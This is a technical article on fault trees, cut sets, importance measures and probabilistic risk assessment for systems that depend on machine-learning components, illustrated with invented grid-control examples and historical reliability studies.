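# Fault-Tree and Scenario Analysis of Compound Failures in AI-Dependent Systems

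## What compound failures are and why machine learning changes the analysis

A compound failure is a system failure that occurs only when two or more faults or adverse conditions coincide. Power grids, aircraft and reactors have backup parts and safety margins so that no single fault makes them fail, and the accidents that still happen tend to be compound failures. Operational research (the mathematics of planning and running large operations) and reliability engineering (the study of how, and how often, equipment fails) provide methods for finding dangerous combinations in advance. Some of these methods trace a failure back to its causes, some follow a fault forward to its effects, and some use a computer to search for the worst case. Engineers developed most of them for hardware, whose parts wear out, jam or stop working. Parts that learn their behaviour from data tend to fail differently,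 so several steps of the analysis need rethinking.

Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety*, a booklet for managers and designers, contains a good example of a compound failure. An airliner with a failed antiskid unit (the device that keeps braked wheels from locking) lands on a slippery runway in a severe crosswind and starts to drift off. The pilot could still correct the drift, but an engine fails at that moment. Two of the four factors are equipment faults and the other two are conditions outside the aircraft. The timing also matters, because if the engine had failed before touchdown, the pilot would have planned the approach around the lost power and treated the slippery runway with more care.

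An AI-dependent system relies on at least one machine-learning component to provide its service. The behaviour of such a component comes from fitting a mathematical function to past data instead of from rules that a person wrote. In a grid control room, a learned model forecasts demand and the output of wind and solar farms, and operators use the forecast to decide how much other generation to keep ready. In a lending business, a model estimates how likely an applicant is to default, and other software uses the estimate to make a loan decision. In a trading firm, a model predicts price movements, and other software turns the predictions into orders. In a robotaxi, learned models identify pedestrians and vehicles in the sensor data and predict where they will move, and the car uses the results to steer.

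### How often two faults coincide

In an invented example, a grid operator relies on a machine-learning forecast of the evening's demand and keeps 4 gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity in reserve above it. One evening the forecast is 31 GW and demand reaches 34 GW, but the reserve covers the difference. On another evening the forecast is right but a 2 GW power station breaks down, and the reserve covers that too. If both happen on the same evening, the operator has only 33 GW to meet a demand of 34 GW and must cut off some customers.

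Let each fault occur on 1 evening in 100. Out of 10,000 evenings, then, the forecast misses on 100. If the power station breaks down on those evenings exactly as often as on any others, it does so on 1 of the 100. The two faults coincide on 1 evening in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. In symbols,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A),

where "P(B given A)" is the probability of B on the occasions when A has happened. Two faults are independent when P(B given A) is the same as plain P(B), and only then may an analyst multiply the two separate figures: 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000.

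Redundancy looks cheap because the failure probabilities of independent components multiply. Making one component a hundred times more reliable is usually hard, and sometimes nobody knows how. But if the component fails 1 time in 100, adding a second one appears to achieve the same gain for about the price of the first, and a third appears to achieve it again. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), the US nuclear regulator's textbook on the subject, gives the standard example of two amplifiers side by side. Each has a failure probability of 1 in 1,000, so they fail together 1 time in 1,000,000 if they are independent.

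That calculation depends heavily on the failures being independent. Suppose the illustrative forecast misses mostly in heatwaves, because its training data included few of them, and power stations also break down more often in the heat. If the station fails on 1 in 10 of the evenings when the forecast misses, both fail on 1 evening in 1,000, or about once every 2.7 years. Each component still fails on 1 evening in 100, so an inspector who tested them separately would find nothing wrong.

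Sometimes the link between failures is visible in the wiring. Suppose, again with invented figures, that two backup pumps each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing from a fault of their own, and that they share a power supply that also fails 1 time in 100. An analyst who treats the pumps separately gives each a failure probability of about 2 in 100 and the pair 4 in 10,000. But losing the supply stops both pumps, so the true figure for the pair is slightly over 1 in 100, about 25 times higher. Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*, written in 1963 to study how a Minuteman nuclear missile might launch by accident, proves that when a failure needs two branches of causes together and both branches contain the same event, multiplying their probabilities as if they were separate always makes the answer too small.

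Real studies have made this error. In the mid-1960s the Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States, paid a contractor to estimate the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident. Bartel (2016) reports in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* that the estimate was between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million billion per year. At the lower end, a reactor could run for hundreds of thousands of times the age of the universe before a major accident. The Commission did not believe the estimate and attributed the error to common causes, meaning several failures with one shared origin. Bartel's example is two pumps that fail because somebody maintained both incorrectly.

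### Components that stop and components that carry on wrongly

Even when components fail independently, multiplying their failure probabilities gives the right answer only if the system survives each fault on its own. Vesely and colleagues show this by revising their earlier example of two amplifiers. They suppose that 90% of each amplifier's failures are "open", meaning that the amplifier goes dead and the other carries the signal. Another 5% are short circuits, and a short in either amplifier disables both. The remaining 5% cover 28 other kinds of fault, which, to be safe, they assume are equally damaging. Single faults now bring the system down with a probability of 2 in 10,000, two hundred times the figure that multiplication gave. Multiplication correctly accounted for dead amplifiers but ignored the effects a faulty amplifier can have while it is still connected.

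When a component stops working, the failure is usually visible. A component that keeps running but gives wrong, plausible output is worse, because everything downstream goes on using that output. Ordinary instruments can fail this way. At the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania in March 1979, the main pumps failed, and so did their backups, after an unauthorised maintenance procedure. A relief valve then stuck open and let coolant escape while the control panel indicated that it had closed. Part of the core melted in this compound failure, which combined equipment failures with a false reading.

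Learned models typically fail by giving a false reading. A demand forecaster is a long formula that turns the weather, the date and recent demand into a number. It produces a number for any input in the right format, even one unlike anything in the data used to build it, and it has no built-in way to signal that it has failed. The computer running it can crash, which is an ordinary loss of function, but a wrong forecast usually looks like a correct forecast for some other evening. A simple range check on the output would catch a forecast of 310 GW but would pass an incorrect forecast of 31 GW.

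*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, similarly argues that AI systems, especially large language models, can fail in ways that mask the errors in their outputs. Classical methods assume that engineers can specify the ways of failing in advance, and the paper argues that this assumption fits such systems poorly. This is an argument rather than a measurement, and it mainly concerns general-purpose systems in open-ended settings. The possible failures of a forecasting model with a single task are easier to bound, but the masking problem still seems to apply fully.

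A fault that nobody notices lasts longer, which makes another fault more likely to occur while it is present, and an analyst can calculate this added risk. The 1963 Minuteman plan treated a failure that normal maintenance would find and repair as present for 48 hours, and a failure outside the monitoring as present for the whole maintenance period. In an example with invented numbers, a fault that arises once a year is present on about 0.5% of days if staff repair it within two days, but on about 16% if it goes unnoticed for 60 days. An independent fault elsewhere in the system is thirty times as likely to coincide with it in the second case.

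Redundancy also helps less with machine-learning models. When a component stops working, the system can switch to a backup, but a disagreement between two forecasts does not alone show which is wrong. Models trained on the same data may also agree and both be wrong.

The plan also assumed that failures occur at random, which is a fair approximation for a valve or a relay. But a fixed forecasting formula makes the same error every time it receives the same input, so its failures depend on circumstances. The circumstances that cause a forecast to fail, such as a freak heatwave or a market panic, often strain everything else too. This is perhaps the most serious difficulty, because the multiplication rule requires failures to be independent.

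Faults are also hard to define for a forecast. Vesely and colleagues prefer events that either happen or do not, such as "valve does not open", and concede that a valve that opens partway is hard to model. A forecast is always somewhat off, like a valve that never opens fully. In the illustrative grid, a forecast error of 3 GW does no harm by itself with 4 GW in reserve but would cause a blackout with 2 GW. The analyst therefore has to decide how large an error counts as a fault before assigning it a probability, and the right threshold depends on the rest of the system.

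### Working backward and working forward

An analyst can look for dangerous combinations by working backward from a failure or forward from a possible cause. Backward analysis starts with a top event, the system failure to be explained, such as "customers lose supply this evening." The analyst asks what could immediately cause it, then asks the same about each answer, stopping at basic events, the faults or conditions that the analysis does not break down further. The resulting diagram is a fault tree. Vesely and colleagues call this backward reasoning deduction and compare it to the work of Sherlock Holmes or an air crash investigator.

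Forward analysis starts with a single initiating event, such as the breakdown of a power station, and traces what could follow. The reserve may or may not start up, and if it does not, the operators may or may not shed load in time. An event tree is a diagram of these possible sequences, with a branch point at each safeguard that may work or fail.

Working backward from an unwanted event often takes less work. In a system of any size, considering every fault of every component and then every combination of faults is "a truly Herculean task", in the handbook's words. A fault tree includes only what contributes to its top event, and the Minuteman analysts found that three trees, for three unwanted events, took them through the whole missile system. But the method doesn't analyze a failure that nobody thought to put at the top of a tree.

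Learned models make it somewhat more useful to work forward from a failure than backward to its causes. An analyst who works backward to "the forecast was 3 GW too low" will often have to stop there, because the model has no broken part that explains the error. The error then becomes a basic event in the fault tree, with its causes largely unexplained. An analyst working forward can ask what happens if the forecast is 3 GW too low and nobody notices, without having to explain the error. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) works in both directions, combining event trees, fault trees and data to estimate how often accidents of each severity occur. The event tree lays out the sequence of events, and a fault tree shows why each safeguard might fail.

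### Listing combinations and estimating their probability

Engineers in this tradition define risk by three questions, which Bartel traces to John Garrick and Stanley Kaplan in 1981: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? An analyst can make a good list of what can go wrong without being able to put numbers on how likely each failure is.

A fuel system in the handbook illustrates this. Two parallel pipes run from the tank to the motor, each with two valves in series. Fuel stops reaching the motor if one valve in each pipe sticks shut, which can happen with four different pairs of valves. A second design adds a link between the pipes, with a fifth valve on it, joining them between their first and second valves. Fuel can then cross from one pipe to the other, so only two pairs can still block it, the two first valves or the two second valves. Both designs have the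 same number of pairs that make it impossible to shut the fuel off if they stick open. By that count the second design is better. The comparison requires no probability estimates, although it tacitly treats every pair as about equally likely to fail.

Vesely and colleagues stress that a fault tree is a qualitative model, though analysts can quantify it and often do. Analysts first use it to list the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of events sufficient to cause the failure being analyzed. This helps somewhat with an AI-dependent system, because analysts can list "forecast low while a station is down", and the operator can act on it, long before anyone has a defensible figure for how often the forecast runs low.

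Failure probabilities are worth much less without a good list of the ways a system can fail. The handbook gives a hypothetical example in which designers duplicate equipment until the failures they have considered occur 1 time in 1,000,000, but an event they left out of the analysis occurs 1 time in 10,000, so they believe their system is a hundred times safer than it is. When a calculation gives a probability like 1 in 10 million billion, according to the handbook, the system will fail far more often than that, in some way the analysis did not consider.

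### Where the methods came from

Fault trees came out of the American missile programme. Boeing's 1963 plan credits the idea to a Bell Telephone Laboratories safety study of the Minuteman launch controls, dated 15 September 1962. Lecture slides by Ericson (1999) name H. Watson and A. Mearns as the inventors and date their work to about 1961. Dave Haasl of Boeing saw the method's value in 1963, and the company applied it to the entire missile and then to its aircraft. By 1971, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), NASA and the aircraft manufacturers had fault-tree tools that could be used for reactors. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed to the Atomic Energy Commission in March 1972 that he calculate and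 add up the probabilities of innumerable chains of component failures. More than 50 people worked on the resulting study for over three years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had since taken over reactor regulation, published it in October 1975 as the first full-scope probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), and withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary a little over three years later.

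## How a fault tree is built and solved

An analyst solves a fault tree by reducing it to its minimal cut sets and working out how likely they are. In an example with invented figures, a grid control room plans each evening's generation using two machine-learning forecasts of demand, a main one and a backup. Both models use the same weather feed. If both forecasts are too low, the control room can use its reserve, and if the reserve is also short, an operator may still notice in time to start more generation. If the forecasts, the reserve and the operator all fail on the same evening, the control room sheds load, which means cutting off some customers to keep the rest of the grid running.

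### Setting the boundary and the top event

Vesely and colleagues tell the analyst to set the system's boundary first and then pick one way the system can fail as the top event. The boundary of the control room might include the models, the weather feed, the reserve and the operator, but exclude the transmission lines. Excluding a component amounts to giving it a failure probability of zero, as Vesely and colleagues point out when they ignore the wires and pipes in one of their examples.

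The top event needs a precise statement of what goes wrong and when, such as "the control room sheds load during the evening peak". "Forecasting trouble" would be too vague, because nobody could say on which evenings it had happened. The 1981 handbook recommends drawing a bigger box on the diagram if the statement does not fit.

The analyst works down from the top event one immediate cause at a time, which Vesely and colleagues call the "Think Small" rule. In their example, a device passes a signal to a receiver, and the failure to explain is that the receiver gets no signal. The device might have had no input, or it might have had an input and passed nothing on. An analyst who goes straight to the missing input leaves out faults inside the device. Similarly, a control room analyst who goes straight from "the forecasts are too low" to "the models are wrong" misses the possibility that a sound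 model is working from bad data.

Another rule, "No Miracles", forbids the analyst to count on a second fault to stop the first. If a corrupt feed pushes both forecasts down, the analyst assumes that the models process the data as usual and that no unrelated error pushes the forecasts back up.

The handbook sorts component faults into primary, secondary and command faults, and these categories carry over fairly well to a forecasting model. A primary fault occurs in conditions the component was designed for, like a bad forecast on an ordinary evening. A secondary fault occurs outside those conditions, as in a heatwave hotter than anything in the training data. In a command fault, the component works properly but receives a wrong signal from upstream, as when a model correctly computes a useless forecast from corrupt weather data. An analyst who checks each model for command faults will identify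 the weather feed as a possible cause of failure. The line between primary and secondary faults is less clear for a learned model than for a pressure tank, because a tank has a rated pressure, while nobody can fully list the conditions a training set covered.

The expansion stops at basic events, and the analyst decides how far down those lie. For trees that form part of a probabilistic risk assessment, NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) recommends going down to the level where failure data exist or the level that captures the dependencies between systems, whichever is deeper. Even if a control room has years of records on how often each model fails, the tree would therefore continue one level further down, to the feed that the models share. NASA also stresses that a tree covers only the faults its analyst judges realistic, so a fault may be missing because someone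 considered it and dismissed it.

### Joining events with gates

Gates connect each event to its immediate causes. The output of an AND gate occurs only if all its inputs occur, and the output of an OR gate occurs if at least one does. A k-of-n gate, or voting gate, needs at least k of its n inputs. AND and OR are its two extremes, n-of-n and 1-of-n, as Ruijters and Stoelinga (2015), in *Fault tree analysis*, a survey of over 150 papers, point out. The illustrative control room needs three gates and five basic events:

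| Event | Meaning | Gate, or probability on a given evening |
|---|---|---|
| S | The control room sheds load | AND: R, D, M |
| M | The forecasts mislead | OR: E, F |
| F | Both models fail | AND: A, B |
| R | The reserve is short | 0.02 |
| D | The operator does not notice in time | 0.1 |
| E | The shared weather feed carries corrupt data | 0.001 |
| A | The main model fails | 0.01 |
| B | The backup model fails | 0.01 |

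The AND gate over A and B is right if the control room always plans for the higher forecast, because both forecasts must then be too low before the plan is too low. If the room looks at the backup only when the main model crashes, a plausible but low main forecast is enough to make the plan too low, and an AND gate would make the room look much safer than it is.

With three models of the same quality, the plan could use the middle forecast. It would then be too low whenever at least two of the three forecasts were too low, so the tree needs a 2-of-3 gate. If the models fail independently, that happens on about 3 evenings in 10,000, compared with 1 in 10,000 when using the higher forecast from two models. Using the middle forecast also protects against a plan that is too high, but that error wastes money and does not cause load shedding, so this tree leaves it out.

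### Reducing the tree to minimal cut sets

Each gate is equivalent to an equation in Boolean algebra, the algebra of statements that are either true or false. With a dot for AND and a plus sign for OR, the three gates are

S = R·D·M, M = E + F, F = A·B.

Substituting the second and third equations into the first and multiplying out gives

S = R·D·(E + A·B) = R·D·E + R·D·A·B.

The control room sheds load if R, D and E coincide or if R, D, A and B coincide. These combinations are the two minimal cut sets. Removing any event from either set leaves a combination that is not enough to cause load shedding.

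MOCUS, the program that Ruijters and Stoelinga list for this top-down method, gets the same result by filling in a table. Each row is a combination of events. MOCUS replaces an AND gate with all its inputs in the same row, and splits a row containing an OR gate into one row per input.

| Line | Rows | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {S} | Start from the top event |
| 2 | {R, D, M} | S is an AND gate, so its three inputs replace it |
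| 3 | {R, D, E} and {R, D, F} | M is an OR gate, so the row splits |
| 4 | {R, D, E} and {R, D, A, B} | F is an AND gate, so A and B replace it |

Line 4 contains only basic events, so the procedure stops. A k-of-n gate would split its row into one row for each choice of k inputs. That makes 3 rows for a 2-of-3 gate and 252 for a 5-of-10 gate. The lists for large trees can grow far too long for anyone to read.

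Most real trees need one more operation, because the same basic event turns up in several places. An analyst who followed the "Think Small" rule strictly would probably have drawn the control room that way. The forecasts mislead if the main forecast is too low (G) and the backup forecast is too low (H). The main one is too low if its model fails or the feed is corrupt, so G = A + E, and likewise H = B + E. The substitution then runs as follows:

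| Line | Rows | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {R, D, G, H} | Start from the expanded top event |
| 2 | {R, D, A, H} and {R, D, E, H} | G is an OR gate |
| 3 | {R, D, A, B}, {R, D, A, E}, {R, D, E, B} and {R, D, E, E} | H is an OR gate |
| 4 | {R, D, A, B} and {R, D, E} | Delete repeats and absorbed rows |

The last line uses two laws of Boolean algebra. The first, X·X = X, reduces {R, D, E, E} to {R, D, E}, because counting the corrupt feed twice changes nothing. The second is the law of absorption, X + X·Y = X. Whenever {R, D, A, E} has happened, {R, D, E} has happened too, so the longer row adds no new way to fail and the analyst deletes it. The analyst deletes {R, D, E, B} for the same reason. The two drawings of the control room have the same minimal cut sets.

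Ruijters and Stoelinga note that ordering cut sets by size roughly orders them by probability, since long combinations are usually less likely. A cut set with a single event would mean that one fault brings the system down, and the control room has none. NASA's handbook adds that a cut set of similar components is a warning of a common cause. A and B are in the same cut set, and both are learned models, possibly with the same training data. Ruijters and Stoelinga explain that no algorithm can find such a common cause from the tree alone, because it isn't in the tree until somebody adds it. An expert has to read the cut sets, suspect the link, and add it as a new basic event joined by an OR gate to each component it affects. E enters the second drawing this way.

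The same algebra also finds the minimal path sets, which are the smallest sets of events whose absence guarantees that the top event does not occur. To find them, an analyst swaps the AND and OR gates and solves the new tree. In the control room example, they are {R}, {D}, {E, A} and {E, B}. Keeping the reserve full would be enough to prevent the top event, and so would having an operator who always noticed. A perfect main forecasting model would be enough only if the feed were also sound.

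### From cut sets to a probability

If the basic events are independent, the probability of each cut set is the product of its members' probabilities. The probability of {R, D, E} is 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.001, or 2 in a million, and that of {R, D, A, B} is 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 2 in ten million. An analyst who left out the weather feed would find only the second cut set and expect load shedding about once in 14,000 years. With the feed included, the estimate is about once in 1,200 years, or 11 times as often.

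In the first drawing no basic event appears twice, so an analyst can calculate the exact probability from the bottom up, one gate at a time. The models fail together with probability 0.0001. The probability of the OR gate above them is one minus the probability that neither of its inputs occurs:

P(M) = 1 − (1 − 0.001) × (1 − 0.0001) = 0.0010999.

Multiplying by 0.02 and 0.1 gives P(S) = 0.0000021998, or 2.1998 in a million.

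The same method fails on the second drawing, although the drawing's logic is correct. G and H each have a probability of about 0.011, and multiplying them as if they were independent gives 0.00012 for misleading forecasts, about a ninth of the true figure. They are not independent because E is in both branches. The 1963 Minuteman plan warned of this error.

Starting from the cut sets avoids the problem, because the reduction has already dealt with the repeats. But the cut sets can overlap, since both may happen on the same evening, and adding their probabilities counts that evening twice. The inclusion-exclusion formula corrects for this:

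P(C1 or C2) = P(C1) + P(C2) − P(C1 and C2).

Both control-room cut sets occur together when all five basic events occur, which has a probability of 2 in ten billion. Subtracting that from 2.2 in a million again gives 2.1998 in a million. Because the sets share R and D, this overlap is five hundred times the product of their probabilities. A common shortcut, one minus the product of (1 − P(C)) over all the cut sets, is exact only when the basic events are independent and no event belongs to more than one cut set.

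With three cut sets, the analyst adds their individual probabilities, subtracts the probability of each pair occurring together, and adds back the probability of all three occurring together. This calculation has 1,023 terms for ten cut sets and over a million for twenty, so analysts often use only the sum of the individual probabilities, called the rare-event approximation. For the control room, this gives 2.2 in a million, which is too high by about 1 part in 11,000.

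The approximation can only overestimate, provided that the cut-set probabilities are right and the list is complete. The size of the error depends on how much the cut sets overlap. Vesely and colleagues say that the approximation is within about 10% when each probability is below 0.1. That holds for two independent events but can fail for a long list. Ruijters and Stoelinga give the case of ten independent cut sets with a probability of 0.1 each, where the sum is 1, which would make failure certain, but the true probability is 0.65. Probabilities of 0.09, which meet the condition, give an error almost as large. It is safer to check the sum, because when it is well below 0.1 the error is small however many cut sets there are.

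This matters for learned models because their failures tend to cluster in unusual conditions, and an analyst may want to solve the tree for those conditions alone. Suppose, again with invented figures, that in an extreme heatwave the probabilities are 0.8 for R, 0.5 each for D, A and B, and 0.3 for E, and that these events are independent given the heatwave. The cut-set probabilities then sum to 0.22, while the exact probability is 0.19, so the approximation is about 16% too high, which is still tolerable.

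### Binary decision diagrams

A binary decision diagram gives the exact probability without the long inclusion-exclusion formula. It is a chain of yes-or-no questions about the basic events, arranged so that every route through it ends in either "load shed" or "no load shed". For the control room, in the order R, D, E, A, B, the questions run like this:

1. Is the reserve short? If not, no load shed. If so, go on.
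2. Did the operator fail to notice? If not, no load shed. If so, go on.
3. Is the weather feed corrupt? If so, load shed. If not, go on.
4. Did the main model fail? If not, no load shed. If so, go on.
5. Did the backup model fail? If so, load shed. If not, no load shed.

Two routes end in load shedding. One answers yes to R, D and E. The other answers yes to R and D, no to E, and yes to A and B. Because the second route includes the answer "no" for E, the two can never happen on the same evening, and their probabilities simply add up:

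0.02 × 0.1 × [0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01 × 0.01] = 0.0000021998.

Multiplying by 0.999 has the same effect as the subtraction in inclusion-exclusion. The diagram also gives the cut sets {R, D, E} and {R, D, A, B}, which are the "yes" answers along each route to load shedding.

A computer builds the diagram by splitting the tree on one event at a time. It works out what remains of the tree if the event has happened and what remains if it has not, then splits each remainder on the next event. When two remainders are identical, it stores only one copy. Calculating the probability from the finished diagram takes time proportional to the diagram's size and handles repeated events correctly.

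The size of the diagram depends on the order of the questions. The control room needs five questions in the order above and seven in the order A, R, B, D, E. In the second order, one route also collects {A, R, D, E}, a cut set that isn't minimal, so the program has to remove it. Ruijters and Stoelinga show a small tree whose diagram has 9 nodes in one order and 13 in another. Even checking whether a given order is the best one is NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows a method that stays fast as the tree grows. In the worst case, the diagram grows exponentially with the number of events. According to their survey, decision diagrams are still usually faster in practice than Boolean substitution.

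### Which events matter most

The total probability does not tell the control room what to fix. For that, analysts calculate importance measures, which rank the basic events. The Birnbaum importance of an event is the difference between the probability of the top event when the event is certain to happen and when it is certain not to. For the weather feed,

P(S given E) − P(S given not E) = 0.002 − 0.0000002, or about 0.002.

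An event's Fussell-Vesely importance, in the form that Ruijters and Stoelinga give, is the probability that the event has happened given that the top event has. For the weather feed, it is the probability of {R, D, E} divided by the total, 2 / 2.1998, or about 0.91. Some analysts count only the cut sets that contain the event. For A, this gives 0.09 instead of the 0.10 in the table, because it leaves out evenings when the main model happened to fail but the corrupt feed caused the top event.

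| Event | Probability | Birnbaum importance | Fussell-Vesely importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, reserve short | 0.02 | 0.00011 | 1 |
| D, operator does not notice | 0.1 | 0.000022 | 1 |
| E, feed corrupt | 0.001 | 0.0020 | 0.91 |
| A, main model fails | 0.01 | 0.000020 | 0.10 |
| B, backup model fails | 0.01 | 0.000020 | 0.10 |

An event's Birnbaum importance does not depend on the event's own probability, so the measure suits decisions about what to protect from getting worse. The feed seldom fails, but on an evening when it does, load shedding is about 900 times as likely as usual. This column is useful to a manager deciding whether to switch off the feed's error checks for a week of maintenance.

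Fussell-Vesely importance shows where the present risk comes from, so it helps in deciding what to improve and, after a failure, what to inspect first. Ending feed corruption would lower the risk by 91%, while a perfect main model would lower it by only 9%. Adding a third independent model would also lower it by 9%, if all three had to fail before the forecasts became misleading. R and D score 1 because load shedding never happens without both, so halving the probability of either halves the risk. The table leaves out costs, and a better alarm for the operator may be cheaper than any work on the forecasts.

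Birnbaum also defined a version that needs no probabilities, which is useful when nobody has a defensible failure rate for a learned model. For each event, it is the share of combinations of the other events in which that event decides the outcome. R and D each decide it in 5 of the 16 combinations, E in 3, and A and B in 1 each. The drawback is that this version treats every combination as equally likely.

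According to NASA's handbook, often only 10% to 20% of the basic events contribute significantly to the top event's probability, and organisations have used rankings of the events' importance to cut the resources they spend by as much as 40% without raising that probability. The 40% is a best case from a handbook that recommends the method. A ranking also depends on the accuracy of the probabilities used to calculate it. If the feed failed 1 time in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, its Fussell-Vesely importance would drop from 0.91 to 0.09, and the two models would account for most of the risk on the forecasting side. The models' importance would also rise if they tended to fail together, a tendency engineers often express as a single number called the beta factor. If the backup failed on 1 in 10 of the evenings when the main model did, the cut set with both models would account for half the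 risk.

### Cut sets and the causes of an accident

Suppose the illustrative control room sheds load one evening. The logs show a short reserve, an operator who did not notice, a corrupt feed and a failed main model. The backup model worked normally on the bad data it received. Before opening the logs, the investigators suspected the feed first because its Fussell-Vesely importance was 0.91. They now want to know which of these events caused this accident, and in particular whether the main model's failure was one of the causes.

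The cut sets do not settle that, because {R, D, E} only shows what is sufficient for load shedding on any evening. An investigator might also apply the ordinary test for a cause, which is whether the accident would have happened without the event. The accident would have happened without the main model's failure, so by this test that failure was not a cause. But the test does not work if the backup model has failed too. Both cut sets have then occurred, and the accident would still have happened if any one of the corrupt feed, the main model's failure or the backup model's failure had been absent. The test therefore rules out all three as causes, which leaves the misleading forecasts with no cause.

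Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a theory of "actual causality" to handle such cases. It repeats the ordinary test while holding some other facts fixed or changing them, under conditions meant to ensure that the change does not itself produce the result. The theory has original, updated and modified versions. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) works out what each version implies for a fault tree.

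They prove that, under the original and updated versions, if every event in a minimal cut set has happened, each is a cause. On the evening when all five basic events happen, all five are therefore causes, which fits the common view that two sufficient causes do not excuse each other. Under the modified version, which allows other facts to be held only at their actual values, the causes are instead the smallest sets of events whose removal would have prevented the failure. On that evening, these are the short reserve, the inattentive operator, the corrupt feed together with the main model's failure, and the corrupt feed together with the backup's failure, so no forecasting fault is a cause by itself.

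More surprisingly, two trees with identical cut sets can have different causes. The paper's example is a lock in Utrecht with a "fish doorbell". Members of the public watch an underwater camera online and ring when they see fish waiting, and the lock operator can also watch the feed. The lock fails to open if the electricity fails, or if the public and the operator both fail to act. In one case, the electricity fails and the public does not ring, but the operator is alert. Under the original version of the theory, the public's inaction is not a cause in the obvious tree, but it is a cause in a logically equivalent tree where the electricity failure appears in two branches.

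The two drawings of the control room differ in the same way. Under the original version, an event is a cause if every event on at least one chain from it up to the top event happened. There is a technical exception for chains on which an AND gate and an OR gate share an input, but only 10 of 54 real fault trees in a benchmark contain such a chain. In the first drawing, the main model's failure leads up to "both models fail", which did not happen on the evening in the logs, so the chain is broken. In the second, it leads to "the main forecast is too low", which did happen, so the model's failure counts as a cause. The updated version also requires that the top event still occur without the alternative inputs to the OR gates along the chain, so the main model's failure is not a cause in either drawing. This version still gives different answers for some other pairs of equivalent trees, whereas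 the modified version depends only on the logic and gives the same answer however the tree is drawn.

Caltais and colleagues regard the dependence on the drawing as useful, because an intermediate event such as "the main forecast is too low" stands for something real that engineers could repair or that might go wrong for a reason missing from the tree. This is a fair argument if the intermediate events correspond to actual parts of the system. But analysts often restructure a tree to make it easier to solve, and they have no reason to expect this to change who or what gets the blame. An investigator who works from such a simplified tree would do better with the modified version. It is also the easiest to compute, because checking whether a set of events is a cause takes polynomial time, whereas the same check is NP-complete for the other two versions.

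## Giving a machine-learning component a failure probability

The fault tree for the control room assigned the main forecasting model a failure probability of 0.01 but gave no source for it. A relay's failure probability would come from records of how often similar relays stick. A trained model's errors, however, recur whenever the same inputs recur. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, calls such errors systematic, and it is not obvious what a probability of failure could mean for them.

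### Chance comes from the inputs

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, dealt with the same puzzle for ordinary programs. A program does not wear out, and its answer to each input is either correct or incorrect. But the outside world supplies the inputs in an unpredictable order, so the errors also arrive unpredictably. The failure probability of a model f is the total probability of the inputs that it gets wrong:

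P(failure) = Σ 1_f(x) × P(x).

The sum runs over every possible input x. P(x) is the probability that x is the next input, and 1_f(x) is 1 if the model's answer to x is wrong and 0 if it is right. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) calls the result the probability of misclassification per random input. It is the classifier's version of the "probability of failure on demand" that engineers use for equipment such as emergency shutdown systems.

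In an illustrative version of the control room, with invented figures, every evening belongs to one of four kinds, and the main model treats all evenings of a kind alike:

| Kind of evening | Share of evenings | Main model's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.95 | Right |
| Public holiday | 0.04 | Right |
| Heatwave | 0.007 | Too low |
| Sudden cold snap | 0.003 | Too low |

The probabilities of the two kinds of evening the model gets wrong add up to 0.01, the figure in the fault tree. Real evenings vary far more than this, and nobody knows the probability of every input or the right answer for each. Engineers therefore estimate the sum by testing the model on a sample of inputs.

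### Why fault trees usually leave software out

In civil aviation, according to Pai, engineers set numerical safety targets for hardware only. The software guidelines omit failure probabilities by design and require a more rigorous development process where the consequences of failure are worse. The recommended practice for fault trees likewise excludes errors in conventional software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that offers no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". By contrast, IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, recommends probabilistic testing of software, though it notes that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

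Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that if engineers treat the rest of a system's risk numerically, exempting the software is unreasonable. They are replying to the view that programmers can correct a logic error once they find it, so the sensible goal is to have none. Their argument is stronger for a learned model, since its developers expect it to make some errors on new inputs, and omitting it from the tree gives it a failure probability of zero. Pai therefore includes the model as a basic event, labelled as insufficient performance, and acknowledges that this departs from normal practice.

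### A sign detector for taxiing aircraft

Pai's example is an emergency braking system for aircraft on the ground. A forward-facing camera supplies images to a neural network that detects No Entry signs, and the system warns the crew when they approach a restricted area. The system can also brake by itself, but Pai analyses only the warning. The pilots should see the sign anyway, so a faulty warning counts as a minor failure, with an allowance of 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. A fault tree divides that allowance among the parts of the system. After an adjustment for the signs met on an average flight, the detector may fail to confirm a sign on at most 2 in 10,000 taxi operations.

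The network does not have to detect the sign in every image. It processes 12 images during the approach, and a simple rule confirms the sign if at least 6 of them contain a detection. This is a voting gate, and the detector fails when the network misses the sign in 7 or more images. If the network misses it in each image with probability p, independently of the other images, then

P(detector fails) = Σ C(12, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(12 − i), for i from 7 to 12,

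where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The result reaches the budget of 0.0002 when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the permitted miss rate a little lower, at 0.1 per image. So, if the images are independent, a network that misses one image in ten is good enough for a function that may fail only twice in 10,000 operations.

The test must also be large enough for the measured miss rate to be close to the true one. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, a bound that holds for any distribution of inputs:

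number of samples ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

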